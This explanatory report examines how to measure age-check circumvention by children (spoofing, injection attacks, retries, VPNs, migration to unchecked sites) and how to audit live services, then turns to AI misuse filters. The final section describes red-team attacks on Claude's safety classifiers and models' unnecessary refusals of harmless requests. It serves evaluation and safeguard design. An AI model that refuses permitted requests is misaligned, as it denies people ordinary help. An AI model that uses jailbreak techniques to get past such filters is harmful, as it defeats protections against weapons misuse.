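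Suppose 1,000 children look for pornography in a month. Of these, 200 try to spoof a site's age check, and 10 succeed. Sixty use a VPN, 30 get an adult's help and 400 find a site with no check. The site can truthfully report that 5% of spoofing attempts succeed, even though 500 of the children reach pornography. Stopping all spoofing would reduce that number only to 490.

### Laboratory tests of spoofing

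Liveness detection is the main defence against photographs and recordings. The international standard for testing it, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023), calls any attempt to fool the sensor with an object or a human feature a "presentation attack". Testers collect attack materials, sort them into types, such as printed photographs or masks, and present each type to the sensor many times.

VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains the test's two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), or false accept rate, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as attackers. As with age estimates, reducing one rate increases the other. VU Security also points out that the standard has no levels, although suppliers often advertise them. The levels come from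 a testing programme run by the laboratory iBeta, so an assessor who sees one should ask which attacks iBeta tried.

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) covers only the attacks tested. If a laboratory tests age estimation on a representative sample of faces, another such sample should give similar results. But no one can draw a representative sample of attacks on age checks or AI misuse filters, because people keep inventing new attacks. ISO/IEC therefore warns against assuming that error rates for one set of attack materials apply to another.

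Average detection rates across attack types can also be misleading. In an example from the standard, one system detects every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while another detects 85% of each type. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because attackers who discover the tenth type can beat it every time.

Ways of getting round age checks spread quickly among children. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey commissioned by the UK government, found that children who had got round the checks had most often learned how from friends. The AVPA told Ofcom that social media posts had led to copycat attacks. A laboratory should therefore report the error rate for the worst attack type as well as the average. Each type needs its own 59 error-free trials to support a claim that its error rate is below 5%,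 so ten types would need 590. The laboratory should also vary the materials and the people using them, because 59 attempts with the same photograph reveal little about how the check handles other photographs.

A low APCER doesn't show how many children get past the age check. A child holding up a photograph must fool the liveness detector and get an age estimate above the challenge age. If the detector misses 10% of photographs and the software estimates that 90% of the adults pictured are above the challenge age, 9% of attempts succeed. The second step adds little protection, because the child can choose a photograph of a 50-year-old. Liveness detection also doesn't stop an older brother from taking the check for the child, because he is a live person in front of the camera.

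Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used facial age estimation, 25 said they used liveness detection. Two others used video selfies, which Ofcom regards as a form of liveness detection, and the remaining two were looking into introducing it. These figures don't measure how well the defence worked. Ofcom found that most services had dealt with some obvious risks, but fewer could show that they had systematically tested their checks in real conditions.

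### False images in the camera stream

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks that take place at the camera or other sensor. In an injection attack, software on the user's device sends the check a recorded or computer-generated video as though the camera had just filmed it. A detector that recognises every printed photograph and mask may still accept the video, because the video has no paper edge or screen glare to detect. A good result under the standard is therefore not evidence that a check resists injection attacks.

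Testing for injection requires a separate trial in which testers control the device and try to replace the camera's output. They should test the phone app and the website separately, because a supplier usually has less control over a web browser than over its own app. Possible defences include checking that the video comes from a physical camera and asking the user to respond to an unpredictable prompt.

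The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) told Ofcom that people had tried to pass age checks with fake driving licences generated online and avatars from computer games. It said these attacks typically work only where a service has disabled or weakened key safeguards. The AVPA's members have an interest in blaming the services' settings, but an assessor can test the claim by running the same attacks against the supplier's recommended settings and the service's actual ones.

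### What retries do

Laboratories usually report the success rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a child would have about a 23% chance of getting in within five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵).

Real attempts by the same child are not independent, because they involve the same face, phone and perhaps photograph. The table therefore compares independent attempts with two other cases that also have an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt. In the mixed case, one child in ten has a 32% chance of passing on every attempt and the others have a 2% chance. In the last case, each child gets the same result every time.

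| Attempts | Independent | Mixed | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 5% |

The 23% figure is not an upper limit, because children can learn from failed attempts, for example by changing the lighting or finding a better photograph. If their chance of success rose from 5% on the first attempt to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on the next four, 56% would get in within five attempts.

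A limit of two attempts would keep the independent case at 10%, but it would send more adults to the fallback check than a higher limit would. If adults fail a fifth of independent attempts, a site sends 20% of them to the fallback when it allows one attempt and 4% when it allows two.

Few services in Ofcom's sample described strict limits on repeated attempts. Three mentioned limits on retries, one mentioned waiting periods between attempts, and 11 removed a method after repeated failures. Waiting periods slow a child down but don't cap the number of attempts. Removing a method leaves the others available, and services offered three methods on average. If a child has an independent 5% chance of passing each of three methods, the chance of passing at least one is 14%.

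A limit on attempts works only if the site can recognise someone who comes back. A site without user accounts may count the same child as a new visitor if they change browser or device. To recognise returning visitors more reliably, the site would have to keep data about people who failed the check, which would reduce their privacy. The limit also doesn't cover attempts on other sites. In Ofcom's monitoring study, the children who visited pornography services went to five in a month on average, so a limit of two attempts per site could still allow them ten.

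### What children say they have done

Ofcom's annual media survey interviewed 3,426 children aged 8 to 17 between November 2025 and February 2026, online and face to face. Among those aged 13 to 17, 16% said they knew how to get round checks that use credit cards, photo ID or face scans. 5% of children said they had done so in the past 12 months.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 online in May 2026, and 39% said they had got round an age check. The question covered any time in the child's life and included tick boxes and typed dates of birth, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between the two results. Of all the children surveyed, 24% said they had pretended to be someone else to get past a check, most commonly by giving a false date of birth. About 3% of all the children (11% of that 24%) said they had used a parent's or relative's ID, and about 1.5% (6%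 of the 24%) said they had used altered images or disguises.

About 4% of all children in the survey also said that a parent had actively helped them get round a check. Technical defences are weak against this kind of help. A one-time passcode can stop a child who has taken a parent's credit card, but not one whose parent reads out the code. Repeat checks would catch some children using access that an adult obtained, but most services in Ofcom's sample did not routinely repeat them. An audit of the live service has to establish who uses an account after the check.

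Children may not want to admit breaking a rule, especially with a parent nearby. BMG Research recruited most respondents through parents, who answered some questions before handing over the device. Later in the survey, 10% of children said they had got past a check by changing their apparent location. This included 4% of all children who had not said earlier that they had ever used a VPN. BMG Research suggests that more children may have admitted it later because the question stressed that nobody would share their answers. Some of these children may have changed their device's region settings instead of using a VPN, but the result suggests that wording can greatly affect an estimate this small.

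Randomised response can make it safer for children to admit that they have got past an age check. Each child secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is an admission, but if 10% of children have got past the check, about 55% of all answers will be "yes". The coin adds a lot of noise, so with 2,000 children the estimated share who got past the check has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points either way. The method could reveal that a reported 5% was really 20%, but it could not reliably distinguish 5% from 8%.

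### What VPN figures can show

Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025, when the child safety duties took effect, to 2.2 million in Ofcom's latest analysis. The figures are estimates by the data company Similarweb and cover mobile apps only. They do not show how many users are children or why people use the apps, and adults who don't want to upload ID also have a reason to use a VPN.

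The choice of data supplier also affects the apparent trend. As BMG Research notes, Ofcom had previously reported that the number of users doubled to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November. Those figures suggested a temporary spike, but the newer data show a lasting increase.

Surveys give some evidence of why children use VPNs. In March 2026, Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 and found that 25% had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. BMG Research put the share who use VPNs to reach age-restricted services at 7%, and found that privacy was the most common reason for using one. Counting every child with a VPN as evading age checks would therefore greatly overstate circumvention.

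A survey of all children can understate VPN use among those a pornography site most needs to stop. BMG Research found that 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds had ever used a VPN. In an Ofcom survey of people who had viewed pornography online, 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the surveys used different samples and having used a VPN does not mean having used it for pornography.

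A site cannot easily count VPN bypasses, because a UK child using a VPN looks like a foreign visitor. A tester can find out whether the age check disappears when the connection appears to come from abroad. This shows whether the bypass works, but not how many children use it. A site could prevent the bypass by applying its check in every country.

### Migration to unchecked sites

Ofcom's best evidence on migration comes from software that recorded which sites 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited. It monitored each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. The children visited 257 pornography services, and 121 of them (47%) made pornography available without an age check.

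That percentage is a share of services, not of children. About 8% of the children visited a pornography service, and half of those, 4% of the sample, visited at least one without age checks. This is only about 28 children, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 6%. The study also left out children aged 15 to 17, who are probably more likely to look for pornography.

Some records show migration directly. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in an earlier phase of the study, before the site introduced age checks, and 25 services in the later phase. Another switched between Google and pornography sites for 25 minutes and ended on a site with no check, where he stayed for a minute and a half.

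Five children visited pornography services in both phases, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. Ofcom sees this as a sign that checks may deter children. But five children are too few to conclude much from, and Pornhub stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026, during the monitoring. Ofcom has since opened an investigation into the site's compliance. A fall in visits can show that children lost interest, but not that the check would have stopped those who persisted.

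Traffic data are harder to interpret because they combine children and adults. In a group of 58 services, visitor numbers fell sharply at those that had introduced checks and were broadly stable at those that had not. Ten of the 17 services without checks gained visitors, and one grew from almost 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Some people may have stopped watching pornography or used VPNs that the data don't capture.

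A site can't stop users from moving to sites without checks by improving its own check. Regulators can act against the sites without checks, and search engines can make them harder to find. In May 2026, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK users. By July, Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had introduced checks or blocked UK users.

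### Why the scale remains unknown

Ofcom calls circumvention low based on what children report, but acknowledges that they may under-report it. It also says that it lacks reliable evidence from large enough samples to determine the scale of circumvention.

Whether 5% is low also depends on which children are counted. The 5% in the media survey is a share of children in general, many of whom have never encountered a strong check. In BMG Research's survey, 45% of children had encountered at least one advanced check, such as facial estimation or an ID upload. If the two surveys were comparable, 5% of all children would be 11% of those who had encountered such a check. If only half of those who had got round one admitted it, the figure would be 22%. The surveys covered different ages and periods, so this calculation is rough, but it shows why the 5% should not reassure a regulator that wants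 to keep out 95% of the children who try to enter.

### A maximum rate or named defences

A maximum circumvention rate that each site could meet in its own way would work badly if it covered all four kinds of evasion together. Surveys cannot measure the total precisely enough to enforce a limit, and the regulator would penalise a site with an excellent check for children who went elsewhere.

A maximum success rate is more practical for spoofing alone, if the regulator specifies the trial. For each listed type of attack, the regulator could require the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of testers who get in, within the number of attempts the live site allows, to be below 5%. It would have to update the list regularly, because passing is little evidence that a safeguard resists attacks that are not on it.

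A rule that requires named defences is easier to enforce. Ofcom fined AVS Group, which operates 18 pornography sites, £1 million for not having highly effective checks. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that AVS relied on uploaded photographs, which Ofcom found children could get round too easily. Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator 1m Ofcom fine* linked the fine to AVS's lack of liveness detection. Ofcom did not need to know how many children had got in. But a site can meet a rule that only requires liveness detection by installing a poor detector.

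A maximum response time would limit the harm from attacks nobody anticipated. If a new trick lets in 20 children a day, 600 get in if the service takes 30 days to fix it, and 60 if it takes three. The time allowed should start when the service could reasonably have known about the trick, because otherwise services would have a reason not to look for it. The service should also recheck users who passed while the trick was working, since fixing the check does not remove children who already got in.

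Ofcom's recommendations are closest to the named-defence approach. They include liveness detection, document authenticity checks and monitoring of new techniques, but no maximum spoofing rate or deadline for fixing a known weakness. A regulator could add both without estimating how many children evade checks nationally. The regulator would still have to measure migration to other sites itself, because no single site has data on where the children it turns away go next.

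## Auditing services in operation

Laboratory tests and spoofing trials measure what a check can do, but an audit of the live service has to establish how the operator uses it, including which version it runs, at what settings and on which users. The evidence ranges from suppliers' claims, which are easy to get but unreliable, to surveys of the child population, which can show whether children are better protected but usually not why.

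### Supplier claims and certificates

Most operators get their information about their age checks mainly from a supplier. Only one of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample used an in-house system. Of all 32 services in the sample, 13 said their supplier had done the accuracy testing, and 15 relied on suppliers for monitoring after launch, typically through dashboards, regular reports or review meetings.

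An auditor can try to reproduce a supplier's figures, but the supplier chose the test subjects, the threshold and which results to publish. The operator may also run the software differently, for example with a lower challenge age than the supplier used in its tests.

A certificate is stronger evidence because someone other than the supplier has judged the product. Eight services told Ofcom that their suppliers had undergone independent testing or certification, but the credentials they named mean different things. Certification by the Age Check Certification Scheme, or against an ISO standard, involves a pass-or-fail decision, whereas NIST only publishes measurements. Technology Readiness Levels, a scale devised by NASA, rate how close a technology is to routine use and do not measure how often it makes mistakes.

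A certificate covers only the version and settings that the certifier tested. An auditor should therefore ask for the full test report and compare the version number, threshold and retry limit it lists with those on the live service.

### The independence of certifiers

Suppliers usually pay for their own certification and can choose who does it, so a certifier that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one.

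The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian government's trial, also certifies age-check products commercially. It was therefore judging an industry that includes its own customers, and it stands to gain work if governments make age checks compulsory. This conflict of interest is a good reason to examine the trial's data as well as its conclusions, though it doesn't show that any result was wrong.

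A news release from the Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) called the project an independent evaluation, and the main report by the Age Check Certification Scheme described suppliers' claims as "independently validated". The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* says that the scheme conducted the trial independently of government. These statements address influence from ministers and individual suppliers, but not the scheme's commercial relationship with the industry. The use of a separate software-testing company, KJR, as testing partner does more to answer concerns about that relationship, as does the published data, which the Guardian used for an analysis by ethnic background that the trial had left out.

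Some criticism came from the trial's own advisory board. Tim Levy of Qoria, a children's safety technology company, resigned from it, claiming that the findings did not match the early results, according to Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole*. Before the trial released its full report, John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected that the board had few privacy experts and rejected the preliminary finding that age checks can be private, robust and effective. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, claimed that the trial had recommended a system that would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. That claim is serious, and researchers can check it against the trial's data.

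A regulator could reduce certifiers' conflict of interest by assigning them itself and paying them from a levy on suppliers. It could also require certifiers to publish failures as well as passes, and have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of their tests.

### The service's own monitoring

A live service has data that no laboratory has, but it rarely knows its users' true ages. The dating services in Ofcom's sample continue to look for children after users pass the age check, through reports from other users and, in most cases, automated detection. Between July and November 2025, they identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed a check as under 18. If the services found every child, the check let very few through, but the figure would be about the same if 1% of those users were children and the services found only one in 25 of them.

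A service can estimate the share of children among users who passed its age check by rechecking a random sample of them. Suppose it asks 1,000 of these users to prove their age by a stronger method, and 900 prove that they are adults, 10 turn out to be children and 90 don't respond. The share of children in the sample is then between 1% and 10%, depending on who the 90 are. This range is wide, but it has an upper limit, which a count of reported children can't provide.

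Ofcom suggests that services consider repeat checks after triggers such as a new login or suspicious behaviour. Triggered checks should find more children than the same number of random checks, but the users checked are not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all users are children. The Age Verification Providers Association's *The problem is not age assurance technology* (2026) recommends periodic rechecks to confirm that the same person is still using the account, and independent audits of checks in live use. The association's members would profit from rechecks, but audits would expose their products to more scrutiny.

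### What Ofcom's information notices found

A regulator with legal powers can require a company to disclose how its checks work. In December 2025, Ofcom sent information notices to the 32 services, asking about the design of their age checks, their monitoring and their costs. Knowingly giving false information in reply is a criminal offence under the Online Safety Act, so the answers deserve more trust than marketing material.

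Some services could describe little testing in their replies. Six mentioned tests with cameras or images of different quality, and six mentioned tests in real-world conditions, such as different lighting. Larger social media services were more likely to describe such tests, while services that relied heavily on suppliers more often cited their suppliers' tests or certificates.

Data on appeals were also scarce. Fifteen services said they had an appeals process involving customer support or manual review, but only six of the 32 told Ofcom how many appeals they upheld. If a service upholds 80% of appeals, its first check may be stopping many adults, or its reviewers may be letting children in. Ofcom tells services with high rates to investigate both possibilities.

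Compelled disclosure can produce only the information a company has, and a service that did not mention lighting tests may still have run them. The next notice could ask directly whether the service has tested its check in poor light and require the results. The answers also date quickly. Ofcom requested data up to the end of November 2025 and published its report in July 2026, by which time the dating services had begun to improve their checks. Ofcom also withheld most services' names, so outside researchers will find it hard to compare a service's answers with its behaviour.

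Regulators should also define each figure they request in a notice, including whether companies should count people or accounts. When Australia's regulator, eSafety, gathered user numbers from social media companies for an earlier report, it could not compare them directly because each company had calculated its monthly users differently. Reddit also did not know how many of its users were aged 13 to 17.

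### What test accounts can prove

Auditors don't need the company's help to see what a new user sees. On a pornography site, they may only need to visit the home page. Ofcom found that eight of the 19 pornography services in its sample showed no content before the age check, four showed blurred images and seven showed clear images. Auditors who visit the site can see whether any of these images are pornographic, but they would miss the images if they only tested the accuracy of the age-check software.

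In July 2026, Reuters' *Australia's teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* reported on a larger exercise by KJR, the testing company from the Australian trial. After the ban on under-16s took effect, KJR opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms covered, each time giving the user's age as 16. None of the nine asked for proof of age, but the tenth, the live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without it. All ten turned away users who gave an age below 16.

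The test shows that the nine platforms accepted the age that the user typed when opening these accounts. They would probably also have accepted "16" from a 13-year-old, because a platform knows little else about a new user. A survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, reported in eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, supports this interpretation. The most common reason children still had accounts was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

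The test does not show that any child got in or that the platforms broke the law. Sixteen is the minimum legal age, so each platform admitted someone who, on the information given, was entitled to an account. The law requires "reasonable steps", and the platforms say the regulator's guidance puts low-friction checks first. Meta told Reuters that the guidance calls for formal verification when a user's behaviour suggests they are underage or when somebody reports the account. It added that it was unclear whether the test accounts had behaved as a real under-16 would. This is a fair objection to using the test to measure age inference, but it doesn't affect the finding about sign-up.

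eSafety replied that increasingly strong checks, properly implemented, leave "no single point of failure". But if the first check stops only children who give their true age, the later ones have to find everyone who lied.

Two of KJR's other observations are weaker evidence about age checks. Some accounts received adverts for youth banking products, which KJR took as a sign that the platform had registered the user's age range, but the adverts may just reflect the age the testers had typed in. X showed pornography to one of the accounts, but a better age check would not necessarily have prevented this, since the account's declared age was already 16.

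Fifty accounts are enough for a general finding but not for comparing platforms. If all nine platforms asked new users for proof at the same rate, a result of 0 in 50 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 6%. But if KJR spread the accounts evenly, each platform had only five or six. A platform that asked 40% of new users for proof would still have had about a one in twenty chance of asking none of the testers.

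Suppliers were quick to use the result. The AVPA, quoted in Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line*, responded that age assurance "has barely been tried" and called for required accuracy levels. KJR may also benefit from stricter rules, because it is a conformity assessment body, an organisation that tests products against standards, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA plots course for age assurance future based on learnings from Australia*. However, anyone can repeat the test cheaply, so nobody has to rely on KJR's word.

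A stronger study would follow real teenagers for several months. An auditor could recruit 14- and 15-year-olds who already have accounts under a false age, so that the study does not expose more children to the platforms, and compare them with a group of 16- and 17-year-olds. With their parents' consent, the auditor would record the day the platform challenged or removed each account. This would measure how many children the platform misses, how many older teenagers it wrongly stops and how long it takes to act.

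### Evidence on age inference

Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's sample ask users for their age and then rely on their own models to infer which users are children. Ofcom asked these services how many users they applied child protections to, and compared the answers with its own estimates, based on several sources, of how many children used each service. In some cases, the company's figure was consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users, but it did not publish the figures.

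Comparing the companies' figures with Ofcom's can overstate how many children a service misses, because the companies generally counted accounts, while Ofcom's estimates included people who use a service without logging in. Suppose a service applies protections to 600,000 accounts, and Ofcom estimates that a million children use it. The service appears to miss 40% of the children, but if 300,000 of them never log in, it has protected as many as 600,000 of the remaining 700,000, or 86%. Two of the four services said they block sensitive content for everyone who is not logged in, which protects children in that group without the service having to detect them.

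Other errors would make the service look better than it is. Some protected accounts may belong to misjudged adults, and some may be children's second accounts. If such accounts make up 200,000 of the 600,000, the service has found only 400,000 of the 700,000 children who log in, or 57%. Even if the totals matched exactly, that would prove little, because a model could flag the right number of users but the wrong people.

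The comparison is therefore a good way to choose which services to investigate, but it can't measure a model's accuracy. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs accounts whose owners' ages are known. The regulator could ask consenting families for their children's account names, then require the service to state how its model classified each account and when.

Ofcom now puts the burden of proof on services that use age inference. They should replace it, or add a method that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, unless they have reliable evidence that their use of inference is highly effective. In April 2025, Ofcom had already told services to consider how they could show that a model detects a significant proportion of children, how long detection takes, and how they protect children in the meantime.

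How quickly a model detects children can matter more than how many it eventually detects. Suppose 100 children join a service. One model detects 90 of them, each after 60 days, and another detects 80, each after 5 days. Over the first 90 days, the first model leaves children unprotected for a total of 90 × 60 + 10 × 90 = 6,300 days. The second does so for 80 × 5 + 20 × 90 = 2,200 days, although it misses twice as many children. Ofcom expects services to avoid this problem by treating every user as a child until the model determines otherwise, but the delay then inconveniences adults.

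According to Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, accepts age inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust check, but not to make up for a weak or missing one. Kick told Reuters that it could not rely on inference because the service was too new to have enough information about its users.

### What happened to children

Surveys and monitoring panels can show whether fewer children reach restricted services or material, without relying on what companies say about their checks. The table gives results from before and after the new duties took effect in each country.

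| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UK 15-to-17-year-olds who visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps | 12% (May 2025) | 12% (December 2025) |
| UK 11-to-17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% (March–April 2025) | 73% (November–December 2025) |
| Australian under-16s with a social media account | 52.4% (November–December 2025) | 42.1% (March–April 2026) |

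The dating result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it comes from a panel with only 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 percentage points either way, so the true share could have fallen by more than half or risen by as much. The time teenagers spent on the apps is better evidence that some were getting in. Ofcom reports that visitors of this age spent an average of one to four hours on each app in December, much longer than it takes to fail an age check.

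The rise in recalled exposure to harmful content, from 70% to 73%, is also about the size of its margin of error. But in the same survey, the share of children who had seen something inappropriate online that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Neither result isolates the effect of age checks, because exposure also depends on how well a service identifies harmful posts and whether it recommends them.

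According to eSafety, the share of Australian under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, but 81.5% still used a platform, with or without an account. At least 39% of under-16s were therefore using platforms without an account of their own, perhaps by watching videos without logging in or by sharing a relative's account. The law covers only account-holding, so a platform could comply fully and still have many child viewers. *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (Chen and Kaye, 2026) reported that eSafety nonetheless blamed the continued use on the companies' failure to implement effective age checks.

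A smaller study, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, found a similar level of use. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Most used their own accounts. In *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, the Age Verification Providers Association took this to mean that platforms had barely switched age checks on. But about two thirds of the adolescents said they had encountered an age verification process. The association's interpretation holds only if many of those checks were weak, such as a request to type in a date of birth.

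The platforms' figures suggest a much larger effect. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) reports that they removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. eSafety's earlier report put 80% of children aged 8 to 12 at about 1.3 million, which implies roughly 325,000 children in each year of age. The platforms therefore removed access to nearly two accounts for every child in Australia aged 8 to 15. Yet a fall of 10.3 percentage points among the about 2 million children aged 10 to 15 would mean only about 200,000 fewer account holders.

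Both figures could be right. Many children had several accounts, some of the removed accounts were probably dormant, and children could open new ones. The first survey also continued into December, when platforms had begun removing accounts. Either way, the number of removals measures what the platforms did, so a regulator should not treat it as the number of children who left.

### Why the results do not isolate a cause

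The platforms' main defence is that they are following guidance under which they should start with low-friction checks and cannot rely solely on government ID. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the Australian trial and is working on eSafety's two-year study, told Reuters that platforms were always expected to start with accounts whose declared age was under 16 and move on to age inference by mid-2026. Later surveys may therefore show a larger effect.

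A before-and-after survey also picks up changes not caused by age checks. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys about four months apart. Children who take part in both are older the second time, and older children use social media more, so ageing could hide part of the ban's effect. Publicity about the ban could exaggerate its measured effect by leading parents to close accounts or making children less willing to admit having one.

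A comparison group helps separate the law's effect from other changes. The study of 408 adolescents compared those just under 16 with those just over. Suppose account-holding fell from 52% to 42% in the younger group and from 90% to 86% in the older one. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law accounts for only 6 points of the younger group's 10-point fall. But the law may also affect 16-year-olds, who may have to prove their age or may lose interest when younger friends leave. The comparison would then understate the law's effect.

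Even a perfect estimate of the law's effect would not show whether the age checks were accurate. The number of children's accounts could stay high because the software misjudges ages, because platforms seldom use it, or because parents help their children. Regulators can better distinguish these explanations with test accounts and compelled disclosure.

A regulator could isolate the effect of a check by asking a platform that is introducing it in stages to apply it first to a randomly chosen half of new users. A confidential survey of both halves would then show how many children the check had kept out. This would leave some children unprotected for longer, so it is easiest to justify when the platform could not have introduced the check for everyone at once.

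### When to audit again

An audit describes a service as it was on the dates when the auditor tested it. If a later change makes only part of the evidence out of date, the auditor can often repeat just the tests that produced that part.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Accuracy and fairness tests, and the choice of challenge age |
| A new threshold, retry limit or fallback check | A test of the whole process on the live service |
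| A new supplier | The full assessment |
| A new attack | Trials of that attack, and checks on users who passed while it worked |
| Different users, or a sudden change in the pass rate | An investigation, then accuracy tests on people who resemble the current users |

Operators may not know about all these changes, because a supplier can update its software remotely. Ofcom expects services to make sure nobody has altered important settings in a way that weakens the check. Contracts should require suppliers to announce each new version before it goes live.

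The pass rate can reveal unannounced drift. If a site runs 10,000 checks a week and 65% of users normally pass, chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure by more than 1.5 percentage points. A jump to 70% should prompt an investigation, although the cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that attracted older users. A steady pass rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in the number of children getting through could offset a rise in the number of adults stopped.

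If approval expired, perhaps after a year, a new audit would catch changes that the supplier hadn't reported and that didn't show up in the data. A supplier that updates its software every month can't recruit hundreds of 17-year-olds for a live trial each time. An independent tester could run each version on a private set of photographs and save the live trial for the annual audit. The tester would have to replace some of the photographs regularly, because a supplier that gets a new score every month can gradually tune its software to the test.

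## Error rates and thresholds for AI misuse classifiers

Assessors can use most of the same steps to evaluate an AI misuse filter as an age check. But the filter's error rates are harder to interpret, because dangerous requests are rare and no record equivalent to a date of birth shows which requests are dangerous.

### How companies build a misuse filter

A company first has to write down what the filter should stop. Anthropic's version, which it calls a constitution, lists in ordinary language the content to block and the content to allow. An example for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Without a harmless list, the filter would tend to block anything that mentions chemicals.

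The researchers trained their classifiers mainly on artificial examples. A language model with no safety training generated requests and answers for the categories on both lists, and the researchers created more versions by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known methods. Another model generated further attacks. Harmless material from contractors helped keep false rejects down.

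This earlier design had separate classifiers for requests and answers. The answer classifier updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and cut the answer off if the score passed a threshold. If scoring had happened only at the end, the user would already have read any dangerous part.

Companies also train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they review past conversations for patterns of misuse. These reviews can find attackers the live filter missed, much as age inference can find children who got past a sign-up check, but by then the attacker has the answer.

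The model's own refusals have no numerical threshold, but developers can still trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports safety tests run with the production filters switched off. Without standing instructions, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its Claude.ai website, it avoided helping with 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The instructions prevented about nine in ten of the harmful answers but caused a few unnecessary refusals.

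### What the 2025 results measured

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false rejects. One limit allowed the false reject rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, and another allowed a rise of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous.

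They then used the classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, and tested them on 5,681 attacks built with techniques they had kept out of training. The guarded model stopped 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running them required 23.7% more computation.

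A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The false reject rate also depends on how much the policy covers. It was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the same methods to a broader policy that included biological and nuclear weapons.

The paper's other main result comes from more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people on an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. No single system in the paper had both the record against human attackers and the low false reject rate, so an assessor should not attribute both results to one system.

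### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues propose a production design that starts with a linear probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that the AI model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score for those exchanges combined both results. The researchers ran the system in the background, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

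| Design | Live requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (2025 design) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues' new system refused 0.05% of live requests, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the 2025 design. It refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but part of that larger gap may come from the unit, since the 2025 test counted conversations and the 2026 test counted requests.

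The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false reject rate, because some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. It therefore puts an upper limit on false rejects, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

### What the latest system cards add

Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter of the same kind for cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that its classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, so the test can no longer measure improvements in later versions. It also says that the filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch in June, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that the newest version of Fable keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

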